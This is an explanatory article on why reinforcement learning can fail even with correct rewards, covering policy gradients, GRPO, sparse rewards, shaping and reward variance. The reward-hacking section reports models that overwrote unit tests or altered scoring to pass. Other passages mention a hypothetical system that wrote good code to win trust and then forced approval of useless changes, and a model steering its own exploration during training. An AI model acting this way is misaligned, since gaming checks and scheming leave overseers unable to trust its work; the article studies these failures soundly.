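# Why optimization can fail even when the reward signal is correct

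## What a correct reward is and what training does with it

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a rule called the reward gives the attempt a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers long applied these methods mainly to games, robots and control problems. Developers now also use them in the later stages of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

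A system trained on perfectly correct rewards may still do badly in use. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes this as a fundamental problem. Much of the writing on what can go wrong in training concerns bad rewards, i.e. scores that leave out part of what the designer wanted. How training can fail with correct rewards depends on what the training algorithm does with a score and on what "correct" means.

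### The training loop

The system under training is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In current systems the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses CartPole as an example, a standard exercise in which a cart must keep a pole upright by moving left or right. The reward is 1 for every time step in which the pole stays up. A rollout ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from the vertical or the cart leaves its track, so the total reward is the number of steps the rollout lasted.

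For a language model, the situation is a prompt x and the rollout is usually the whole answer y, which receives a single score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the answer with a known solution or running submitted code against tests. A language model also starts reinforcement learning with many abilities and habits learned from a large body of text, whereas a CartPole policy typically starts with random parameters.

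In each round of training, the policy samples some rollouts, the reward scores them, and an update shifts the parameters to make the higher-scoring rollouts more probable. The next round samples from the updated policy, so the policy in effect produces its own training data. After many rounds, the developers deploy the policy, and it may encounter situations that training never included.

The quantity that all this is supposed to raise is the expected reward, the average score over the training prompts D and over the answers that the policy would give to them:

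$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and R(x, y) is the score. To raise J, the algorithm needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of θ increases J fastest. For a single prompt, J is the sum over all possible answers of π_θ(y | x) R(x, y). Only the probabilities depend on θ, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over the policy's own answers:

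$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

This is the basic policy gradient formula. A computer can estimate the average by sampling answers, each of which contributes a push towards making itself more likely, in proportion to its reward. Most methods first subtract a baseline from the reward, for instance the average reward for that prompt. This makes the estimate less noisy but leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities must sum to 1 and so equal pushes on all answers cancel on average. The difference is called the advantage, and it measures how far an answer's reward lies above or below the policy's average. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

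In this formula, R appears inside an average over answers that the policy samples. A reward function may have a value for every conceivable answer, but its values on answers the policy never samples have no effect on the parameters.

### A group of four answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a language model on mathematics, estimates the average reward from a small group. For each question it samples G answers, obtains their scores r₁ to r_G, and gives answer i the advantage

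$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Every token of the answer (a word or piece of a word) receives the same advantage. The full method also limits how far one batch of answers can move the probabilities, and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. With 64 answers per question, this training took a model of 7 billion parameters from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

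Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the policy's four answers are 408, 398, 418 and 400. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The right answer is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong answer is 0.25 below it. Dividing these deviations by the rewards' population standard deviation, about 0.43, gives the right answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. The update makes the text that ended in 408 more likely and the other three texts less likely.

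An answer's advantage depends on more than its own score, so a correct score can produce a large update, a small one or none. Some programs compute the standard deviation by dividing by three instead of four, which gives +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, along with group size and the diversity of rewards, among the factors that affect how informative the estimate is. The other answers in the group also matter. If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have received only +0.58, although its reward would still have been 1. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the question produces no update. *Why2Speak* (2026) observes that a policy that is confidently wrong gets little or no gradient on the prompts where learning would be most valuable.

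### Three meanings of "correct"

The ground truth reward, R*, is the score that measures exactly what the designer wants, and R is the score that training uses. R can be correct in three senses. In the least demanding sense, R is correct on the training data, meaning that it equals R* on every rollout that training scored. A different sense requires R to rank all possible outputs to a prompt in the same order as R*, even if the scores themselves differ. In the most demanding sense, R is correct everywhere, meaning that it equals R* for every possible output in every situation.

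A reward can be correct in the weakest sense, on all the training data, without being correct in the strongest sense, everywhere. For example, a developer trains a model to name the larger of two numbers, but the checking program has a bug that makes it compare the numbers as text, character by character, the way a dictionary orders words. All the training prompts use two-digit numbers, such as 37 and 52, for which this comparison always gives the right result, so every score in training is correct. But given 9 and 10, the program would treat 9 as the larger, because the character 9 comes after the character 1.

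Now suppose the developer finds the bug and fixes it before training. Every rollout receives the same score as it would have with the bug, so with the same random choices, the updates and the final policy are identical. Whether that policy handles 9 and 10 properly depends on how it generalizes from two-digit numbers, not on the fix. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Pop quiz* makes the general point that the reward a function would have given in a situation absent from training has no causal influence on the final model.

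A reward can rank every outcome correctly and still favour the wrong action if the sizes of its scores are wrong. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* describes two kinds of action, one always worth 1 and the other rated 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. If those ratings are the true values and the policy cannot tell beforehand which risky attempts will succeed, the risky kind is worth 4 on average and the policy should choose it. If a reward instead scores the three outcomes 2, 1 and 0, the order is still correct, but the risky kind averages 0.8 against 1 for the safe kind, so training on expected reward would favour the safe kind. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a true reward represents the designer's preferences between single outcomes and also between probability distributions over outcomes, which a ranking of single outcomes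 does not determine.

Correctness everywhere is the hardest sense to define. When the task is comparing numbers, the right score is clear even for an unfamiliar pair, but when the reward is based on human judgement, several scores may be reasonable in circumstances unlike any the judges have seen.

### Two hard cases

Many RLVR checks score only the final answer to a mathematics problem. A model that reaches 408 gets a 1 whether it multiplied soundly or made two mistakes that cancel. *Pop quiz* distinguishes two standards for good feedback: rewarding good outputs, and rewarding good outputs produced for the right reasons. The first is better for the present purpose, though other writers choose differently. If the designer asked for the product of two numbers, then 1 is the correct score for 408, whatever the reasoning. The stricter standard would make almost any failure a reward error by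 definition, including cases where a system behaved well throughout training for bad reasons, and would leave little to ask about correct rewards.

However, scoring only the answer can produce wrong rewards when the designer asked for the reasoning itself. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes tasks in which a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often skip the rule and list each example's label. The verifier wrongly accepts this because it checks only the labels.

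Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test suite that omits empty lists will pass a program that crashes only on them. If the policy writes such a program during training and receives full reward, the reward is wrong on a training rollout and so is correct in none of the three senses. If the policy never writes one, the reward is correct on the training data, though still not everywhere. Correctness in the weakest sense therefore depends on both the reward and the rollouts. A reward can stop being correct in this sense partway through training, when the policy has changed enough to write new kinds of programs.

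Nobody can tell from the training log alone whether the reward was correct. Moya and colleagues divide accepted answers into correct ones and accepted errors, and the expected reward depends only on their sum. If the share of answers that pass rises from 50% to 60% while the share of errors among them rises from 10% to 40%, the reward goes up, but correct accepted answers fall from 45% to 36% of the total. They prove that the complete record of training (prompts, answers, verdicts, parameters, gradients) has the same distribution whether or not the accepted answers include errors, provided it holds no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. A program that monitors only this record therefore cannot detect the errors. They propose auditing some accepted answers independently, and in their language model experiment a correction based on such audits reversed a fall in correctness.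 Without such a check, the claim that a reward was correct in training is an assumption, unless the task is simple enough that the verifier cannot accept a wrong answer.

### Reward hacking, and outer and inner alignment

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting an error in the reward. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) collects cases from coding tasks in which trained models overwrote the unit tests, altered the scoring function or ended a program early to get a pass. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It compares the true reward with a proxy, the score that training uses in its place, and calls the pair hackable if the two rewards rank some two policies in opposite order. In its example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the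 attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. But when all policies that choose their actions with some probability are included, a pair is unhackable only if one reward is constant or both rank all policies the same way.

A proxy can be hackable even if the optimizer never finds the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore proposes judging reward hacking by its outcome. Hacking has occurred when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy. In the paper's traffic example, the base policy is typical human driving, and the hacking policy leaves cars waiting on a motorway slip road for arbitrarily long periods.

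Reward hacking requires the score to disagree with the truth, so the natural remedy is to fix the score. When the reward is already correct on the training data, there is nothing in it to fix. Hacking typically shows up as rising reward and falling quality, whereas a correct reward may stay low because learning has stalled, or may be high and deserved throughout training, with problems appearing only in new situations.

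Writers on AI safety often sort such cases into outer and inner alignment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines outer alignment as the problem of providing well-specified rewards, and inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that the policy learns desirable goals. *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes a test for a trained policy that acts competently but undesirably in a new environment. The failure is outer if the original reward function would give that behaviour high reward, and inner if it would give it low reward. Inner failure is also called goal misgeneralization, in which the policy competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted a correct reward in training. The objection is that the classification depends on one's assumptions. *Pop quiz* describes presenting two stories to more than ten alignment researchers. In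 one, programmers correctly judge every code change that a system submits in training, and after deployment the system forces people to approve useless changes. Most called this an outer failure. The other story adds only that the system had been planning this all along and wrote useful code to win trust, and almost everyone called that an inner failure. To classify the shorter version, one must decide what reward the programmers would have given in a situation that never arose. *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* counts every failure to generalize from training to deployment as outer, as long as the optimization itself succeeded. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* replies that one has to stipulate what the reward is responsible for and what the training process is responsible for. According to a summary by the research centre CHAI,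 *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), Alex Turner objects to the strategy behind the distinction. He argues that capturing what people want in a training objective, and then getting the system to care only about that objective, adds difficulties that the original problem did not require.

Asking whether the training scores were right avoids the worst of this, because the question concerns scores that somebody actually gave. It also covers failures that the outer and inner labels leave out, such as a policy that never becomes competent.

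### Where failure can enter

Even with a correct score, training can still fail at several points. Sampling can miss a behaviour, and a behaviour that the policy never tries never receives its reward. The update from scores to parameters can be tiny, noisy or biased, as the group of four suggests. Coverage can be poor, so that the training prompts and rollouts leave out situations and behaviours that matter. The network may be unable to represent the behaviour that the reward favours because it is too small or lacks the information it needs. Finally, generalization can fail. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a language model as a mixture of simpler policies, from which training promotes those that score best on the training tasks and suppresses the rest. If the promoted policies behave badly outside those tasks, the trained model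 will too, even if every score that promoted them was correct.

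## When training never samples the good behaviour

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices in a row, each between left and right. One sequence earns a reward of 1 and every other sequence earns 0, which is exactly what the designer wants. A policy that starts by choosing at random finds the correct sequence with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in 1,048,576 attempts. Until then, every attempt scores 0, even one with 19 correct choices.

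In the policy gradient formula, each attempt contributes to the update in proportion to its reward, so failed attempts contribute nothing. The expected reward does have a slope: if the policy makes each of the 20 choices correctly with probability p, it succeeds with probability p²⁰, and at p = 0.5 the derivative, 20p¹⁹, is about 0.00004. But the algorithm has to estimate that slope from samples, and a batch without a success gives an estimate of exactly zero. At p = 0.5, the chance of even one success in 10,000 attempts is just under 1%. A policy that starts out making each choice correctly 90% of the time succeeds in about 12% of attempts, and ordinary training can improve it from there.

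### Sparse and deceptive rewards

Researchers call a reward sparse if a policy must do many things right before it earns anything. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020) gives the example of a household robot that earns a reward only when it reaches the coffee machine. Rewarding the robot for getting closer would give more frequent feedback, but it can be deceptive, because heading straight for the machine may lead to a dead end.

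A correct reward can also be deceptive. Suppose that in the 20-choice task the policy can also stop at the start and receive 0.01, and that stopping is worth that much to the designer. For a random policy, continuing yields only about 0.000001 on average, so training will make stopping more likely, which leaves even fewer attempts that could find the reward of 1.

The best-known example of sparse reward is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player must make long sequences of precise moves before scoring. The usual remedy was intrinsic reward, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Go-Explore* (2019) suggested two reasons why this often failed. The agent can use up the bonuses near a promising area, move elsewhere and lose track of that area (detachment). The random moves it makes to explore can also prevent it from returning to a distant place it has already reached (derailment).

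The Go-Explore algorithm keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping similar-looking screens. It picks a situation from the archive, restores the game to that exact state, explores from there with random actions, and adds whatever is new to the archive. A second phase trains an ordinary policy to imitate the best runs while random disturbances alter the game. Ecoffet and colleagues report that the resulting policies averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, against 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm and 4,753 for an average human. On Pitfall, where earlier algorithms had scored nothing under the same test conditions, the Go-Explore policies averaged 6,954.

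The same team simulated a robot arm that earns a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm, found no rewards in a billion frames of training, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used for exploration. An agent with intrinsic rewards also found none in a billion frames. It received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Go-Explore's final policies succeeded in 99% of trials. The main limitation of Go-Explore is that it restores exact earlier states, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible in the physical world. The team also built a version that uses a trained policy to return to earlier states.

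Two of the team, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had earlier proposed a more radical answer to deceptive rewards. Their novelty search ignores the objective while searching and favours behaviours that differ from those it has already found. In a maze where the direct route towards the exit is a dead end, a search that favours closeness to the exit gets stuck there, whereas novelty search moves on to new places and may find the exit. In a large space, however, most new behaviours are useless.

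A policy can also get stuck on a behaviour that earns some reward early in training. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes a run on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose reward is its speed. The trained policy moved forward lying on its back. Irpan guesses that random exploration first hit on falling forward, which scored more than standing still, and that training made this a habit. A hard push then turned the fall into a backflip, which scored a little more. Learning to move while upside down was then easier than learning to get up and run. If running upright is faster, the reward already favours the running that the designer wanted, even though it measures only speed. In that case, a more accurate reward would not have got the robot back on its feet. Irpan considers such local optima (policies that any small change makes worse) much more common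 than reward hacking. As of 2018, he knew of no exploration method that worked consistently across environments.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

If success is too rare, a developer can add rewards for partial progress, which researchers call reward shaping. Careless shaping changes the task. In a boat-racing game that Irpan mentions, the score includes points for power-ups that help a boat finish faster, but collecting them earned more than finishing the race.

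In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The developer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a number, usually a rough measure of how promising it is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the factor by which the learner discounts rewards for each step of delay. Over an attempt of T steps, the extra rewards add up to

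$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential of every final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends on the starting state and on nothing the policy does, so all policies' scores shift by the same amount and the best policy is still the best. With γ = 1, a loop that ends where it began earns no bonus at all, so going round in circles does not pay.

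In the 20-choice task, let a wrong choice end the attempt, and let Φ be the number of right choices so far divided by 20. With γ = 1, each right choice now gives an immediate reward of 0.05, and a mistake after k right choices gives a reward of −k/20, because the potential drops back to zero. The total reward is still 0 for a failed attempt and 1 for a successful one.

This cancellation also limits what shaping can do. Shaping helps algorithms that judge each choice by the immediate reward plus an estimate of the next state's value, because right and wrong choices now score differently from the first step. It doesn't help algorithms that give the whole attempt one total score, as GRPO usually does, because the totals have not changed. The developer also needs a potential that tracks progress, and finding one for an unsolved mathematics problem may be nearly as hard as solving it.

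### Groups with no success

A language model does not start from random choices, but on hard questions it can face the same difficulty. If each answer is correct with probability w, independently of the others, then a group of G answers contains no correct one with probability (1 − w)^G. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, gives the values for groups of eight:

| Chance that one answer is correct (w) | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
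|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all eight answers are wrong | 98.4% | 92.3% | 66.3% | 43.0% |

At w = 0.002, a group would need about 350 answers for an even chance of containing a success.

As with the four answers to 17 × 24, GRPO learns nothing from an all-wrong group, because no answer scores above or below the mean. (The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The question can still produce an update only through the penalty for drifting away from the reference model, if there is one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that when rewards are 0 or 1, only groups containing both a success and a failure have nonzero advantages. The problem also occurs outside GRPO. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, which gives hard prompts extra weight,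 and notes that a prompt with no correct sampled answer still contributes no gradient, because there is nothing for the weight to multiply.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far beyond the model, so every attempt in every group failed.

Zhou points out that when every answer in a group is wrong, training does not reward those answers either. But updates from other questions change the same parameters and can make a rare correct answer rarer before training has sampled it. This may be one reason training can lower pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The chance of sampling a success also depends on the model's behaviour. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that a model could influence what it explores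 during training.

### How much the starting model must already cover

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied in theory how far a base model's existing abilities limit what training can find. They measure these abilities by a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

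Here π_ref is the base model, and π* is the policy that training should reach, which has the best trade-off between reward and closeness to the base model. If π* gives some answer half the time and the base model gives it once in a million, the coefficient is at least 500,000. The coefficient is roughly the number of answers one must sample from the base model to get a good one.

Their main lower bound concerns any algorithm that interacts with the model by sampling answers from it. Unless the algorithm obtains rewards for at least an eighth of all possible answers, which is hopeless for text, the number of samples it needs in the worst case is at least of the order of

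$$\min\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\; e^{1/(2\beta)}\}$$

where β is the weight of the penalty for leaving the base model, rewards differ by at most 1, and the model has sufficiently many adjustable dimensions. The proof hides a single good answer that the base model almost never gives. An algorithm can then search blindly through parameter settings, which takes time exponential in the number of dimensions, or it can draw about C_cov answers from the base model until the hidden one appears.

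Foster and colleagues present an algorithm that requests scores only for answers whose scores would provide new information. The number of scores it needs does not grow with the coverage coefficient (up to logarithmic factors), but the number of answers it draws does. So even with unlimited, perfectly accurate scores, the algorithm would still have to search for a good answer. The theorems apply to a simplified kind of model, in effect one where training adjusts only the last layer. Under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores from partly written answers can replace the coefficient for whole answers with one for single tokens. In the 20-choice task, the coefficient would be about a million for whole answers and about two for single tokens.

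Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles to control how often the models had seen each behaviour. In a typical puzzle, each attempt to open a chest with a key works four times out of five, but in a few games the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. If the lock changes in 5% of games, two failures with the key make it 57% likely that the lock has changed, so with only one move left the hammer is the better choice. The models received a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time.

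Nine of 10 reinforcement learning runs with small groups learned to switch to the other tool when the puzzles had shown that switch in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, but none of 90 runs did when the puzzles had shown it in 1 of 232 or fewer. Training even cut the models' small probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards.

To predict which runs would learn, the researchers calculated the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. If an attempt at problem i does so with probability qᵢ, and each group holds N attempts, this number is

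$$\sum_i\,[1-(1-q_i)^N]$$

with one term for every group in the run. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning the switch, about 10 gave it one chance in ten, and about 80 gave it nine in ten. The count explains why large groups did badly on a fixed budget. With groups of 256 attempts, 1 run in 10 learned, against 9 in 10 when the same number of attempts came in groups of 4 or 16, since a second success within a group adds little to the first.

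The count also suggests that a behaviour which training seems unable to find may only need a larger training budget. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the 1-in-232 switch, close to the 15.1 that the formula predicted. Near the threshold, success depended largely on chance. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine rules tested, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some, so a developer who tries a method once may draw the wrong conclusion about it. Restarting made success less likely. When the researchers split one budget into eight restarts from the base model, 3 of 10 attempts at the experiment produced a run that learned, compared with 9 of 10 without the split. The figure of 35 applies to this artificial world and its models of at most 85 million parameters. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues have not yet tested the count on a large pretrained model.

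### Making the first success likelier

Making a language model's output more random does not seem to be enough to make it sample good behaviour. *POPE* (2026) tested several standard exploration methods on a set of hard problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. Long training without these methods produced some success on about 6% of the problems. The exploration methods made similarly few problems solvable, while the randomness of the model's output grew uncontrollably.

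*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tests other remedies on a task where the model never succeeded. Ten paths of ten nodes each lead out from the centre of a graph, and the model must write down the path to a given end point. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, and so did three methods designed for rare rewards. Two score each reasoning step by how much it raises the chance of success, which they estimate by completing the answer several times from before and after the step. If all the completions fail, both estimates are zero, and so is the step's score. When a stronger model wrote the completions, the scores were often nonzero, but the trained model still failed and often began repeating characters. The third method optimizes for at least one success in several attempts, and its training became unstable.

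The model learned to solve the large graphs with the same ordinary algorithm when half the training data consisted of easier graphs with five paths of five nodes. Not every easy problem helped. On graphs with only two paths, the model learned to try two branches and then answer, and on graphs with very short paths it learned a simple lookup. Neither method works on the large graphs. Training on a mixture of all the sizes succeeded, so in this case the developer did not need to know in advance which problems would help. The remedy still requires some related problem that the model can already solve.

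Another option is to make the hard problem easier. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) takes problems that a model failed in all 64 attempts and rewrites them in more constrained formats, such as multiple choice, which raises the success rate. With four options, even a random guess is right 25% of the time, so only 10% of groups of eight guesses contain no success. After fine-tuning, the gains carried over to the original open-ended problems.

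A developer can also supply part of the solution. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes the model on solutions that interleave its own reasoning with an expert's before starting reinforcement learning. In *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a model learns poorly from expert solutions that differ from what it would write itself. They give the model only the correct final answer as a hint, keep the reasoning that reaches it, and train the model to predict without help what it predicts when shown this reasoning. On chemistry questions, ten hours of training raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B from 41.5% to 82.9%, compared with 73.9% with GRPO and 78.4% with an expert's reasoning in place of the model's own. The model started far from zero, so this comparison is mostly about speed and final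 accuracy. Their results on difficult logic puzzles, where some of the rival methods failed entirely, are closer to the case where training never samples the good behaviour.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest demonstration that training can start from almost nothing. Its benchmark, DELTA, includes a family of programming puzzles called Manufactoria-HAS, in which the model must design a factory that sorts robots by the pattern of colours on a tape. The researchers invented the puzzles and the programming language, so the model could not have seen solutions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. GRPO made no progress when the reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise.

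The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests passed. Learning began but levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. The researchers then switched back to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 more steps, under 1% of programs passed. The success rate then rose sharply, and the model eventually solved the whole family of problems. The researchers call this grokking, a term for sudden learning after a long plateau, and observed it in other models and tasks too. The pass/fail reward that had failed with the original policy therefore worked when training started from the partly trained one.

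A model with a pass@128 of zero may still have a small chance of success. With 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems, 12,800 failures in a row are compatible with an average success rate of about one in 4,000. The experiment shows that partial credit can make a very rare success common enough to learn from.

Partial credit for each test passed does not always lead a model to a fully correct program. On a harder family of puzzles, Manufactoria-PREPEND, the share of tests passed rose modestly and then stalled, and no program ever passed them all. Partial credit is itself a proxy reward, and a program that passes most of the tests may need extensive changes to pass every one. Training first on easier puzzles was no more reliable. The model nearly mastered Manufactoria-HAS after practising on a family that, like HAS, involves matching colour patterns. When it practised instead on a family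 of similar difficulty that involves reading the colours as binary numbers, its pass rate on HAS remained low.

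## Slow learning under an accurate reward

A policy can sample good answers, receive correct scores for them and still hardly improve. In the 20-choice task, a batch without a success gave the algorithm no estimate of the gradient of the expected reward. But the gradient can also be close to zero, and then even an algorithm that computed it exactly, without sampling, would change the policy very slowly.

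### Reward variance

The slope is nearly flat when the answers that the policy is likely to give have similar rewards. Each answer contributes to the exact policy gradient in proportion to its probability times its advantage, and these likely answers all have advantages close to zero. An unusually good answer has a large advantage, but its probability is too low for it to add much to the gradient.

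Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, use the reward variance to measure how far the rewards of likely answers differ:

$$\mathrm{Var}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y)-\bar R(x))^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y)-R(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here y and y′ are two answers that the policy samples independently, so the reward variance is half the average squared difference between their rewards. The symbol R̄(x) stands for the policy's average reward on the prompt. Applying a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) to the policy gradient formula, with advantages in place of rewards, gives an upper limit on the gradient:

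$$\|\nabla J\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[R]}\;\cdot\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2}$$

The second factor depends on the policy but not on the reward. If the reward variance is close to zero and the second factor is not enormous, the gradient is close to zero too.

The variance can be low because success is rare. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the policy is correct with probability w, the variance is w(1 − w). That is 0.25 at w = 0.5 but about 0.002 at w = 0.002. It is also zero at w = 1, where the policy has nothing left to learn. The variance can also be low because the scores are close together. If four equally likely answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the variance is 0.1125. If they score 0.503, 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500 instead, the order is the same but the variance is 90,000 times smaller. Ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward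 model's quality, is the same for both sets of scores because it depends only on the order.

### How much time a low variance costs

A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will be slow, since the slope could steepen after a few steps. Razin and colleagues prove a limit on how fast this can happen. Their result covers language models that choose each token with the softmax function. Such a model computes a number for each option, called a logit, and gives the option a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Let t_γ be the training time needed to raise the expected reward on some prompt by an amount γ. Then

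$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}[R]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the average runs over the training prompts and the variance is that of the starting policy. If the variance is a thousand times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer, other things being equal. The bound holds whichever reward one uses to measure the improvement. A proxy with low variance therefore also delays any rise in the ground truth reward. And if the ground truth itself barely separates the policy's likely answers, training directly on it is slow.

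The proof starts from the earlier result that low reward variance makes the gradient small. It then shows that the higher derivatives, which determine how quickly the gradient changes, are also small. The parameters therefore move slowly and stay for a long time in a region where the gradient is still small.

The factor C depends on γ, on the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, on the maximum length of an answer, and on how strongly the network's logits respond to changes in its parameters. The last of these can change during training, and if it grew a great deal, the bound would become weak. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen in theory, but they take the strong link between variance and learning speed in their experiments as evidence that it does not happen in practice.

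### Perfect ranking and slow improvement

Razin and colleagues prove two further theorems that compare reward models. Both theorems assume a tabular policy, in which every possible answer to every prompt has its own adjustable logit.

The first theorem is that, for any starting policy, some reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, yet training on it takes arbitrarily long to raise the ground truth reward. Another reward model ranks almost every pair wrongly but produces the same increase quickly. The slow model's scores are in the right order but all lie within a tiny interval. The fast model gives one good answer a reward of 1 and all other answers rewards near 0, in the wrong order among themselves. With 1,000 possible answers, it ranks at most 0.2% of the pairs correctly. Training still works because it makes the one good answer more likely, in a time roughly inversely proportional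 to that answer's starting probability.

Razin and colleagues prove that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast improvement and others to slow improvement. The theorem shows only that such models exist, so it does not imply that accurate reward models are usually slow. The perfectly accurate model in the theorem is correct only in how it ranks outputs, and its scores need not equal the ground truth.

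The slowness comes from how policy gradient methods use scores. A developer can also use a reward model without further training, through best-of-N sampling, which means sampling several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, because picking the top answer requires only the order of the scores.

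According to the second theorem, the best reward model depends on the starting policy. Suppose answers A and B are both good. One reward model gives 1 to A and −1 to everything else, and another gives 1 to B and −1 to everything else. A policy that often produces A and almost never produces B improves quickly with the first model and arbitrarily slowly with the second. For a policy that often produces B and almost never produces A, the second model is better. This can be true even if both policies start with the same average ground truth reward.

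Razin and colleagues tested this by training several small language models with four publicly available reward models. The table gives the increase in ground truth reward for three of the starting policies, averaged over three runs.

| Reward model | Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
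| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

The best-performing reward model was different for each policy, although the lead for Pythia-1B is within the variation between runs. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three policies, and its scores rose the most during training. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' answers, and as a result much of that rise did not correspond to a rise in the ground truth reward.

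### When a proxy beat the ground truth

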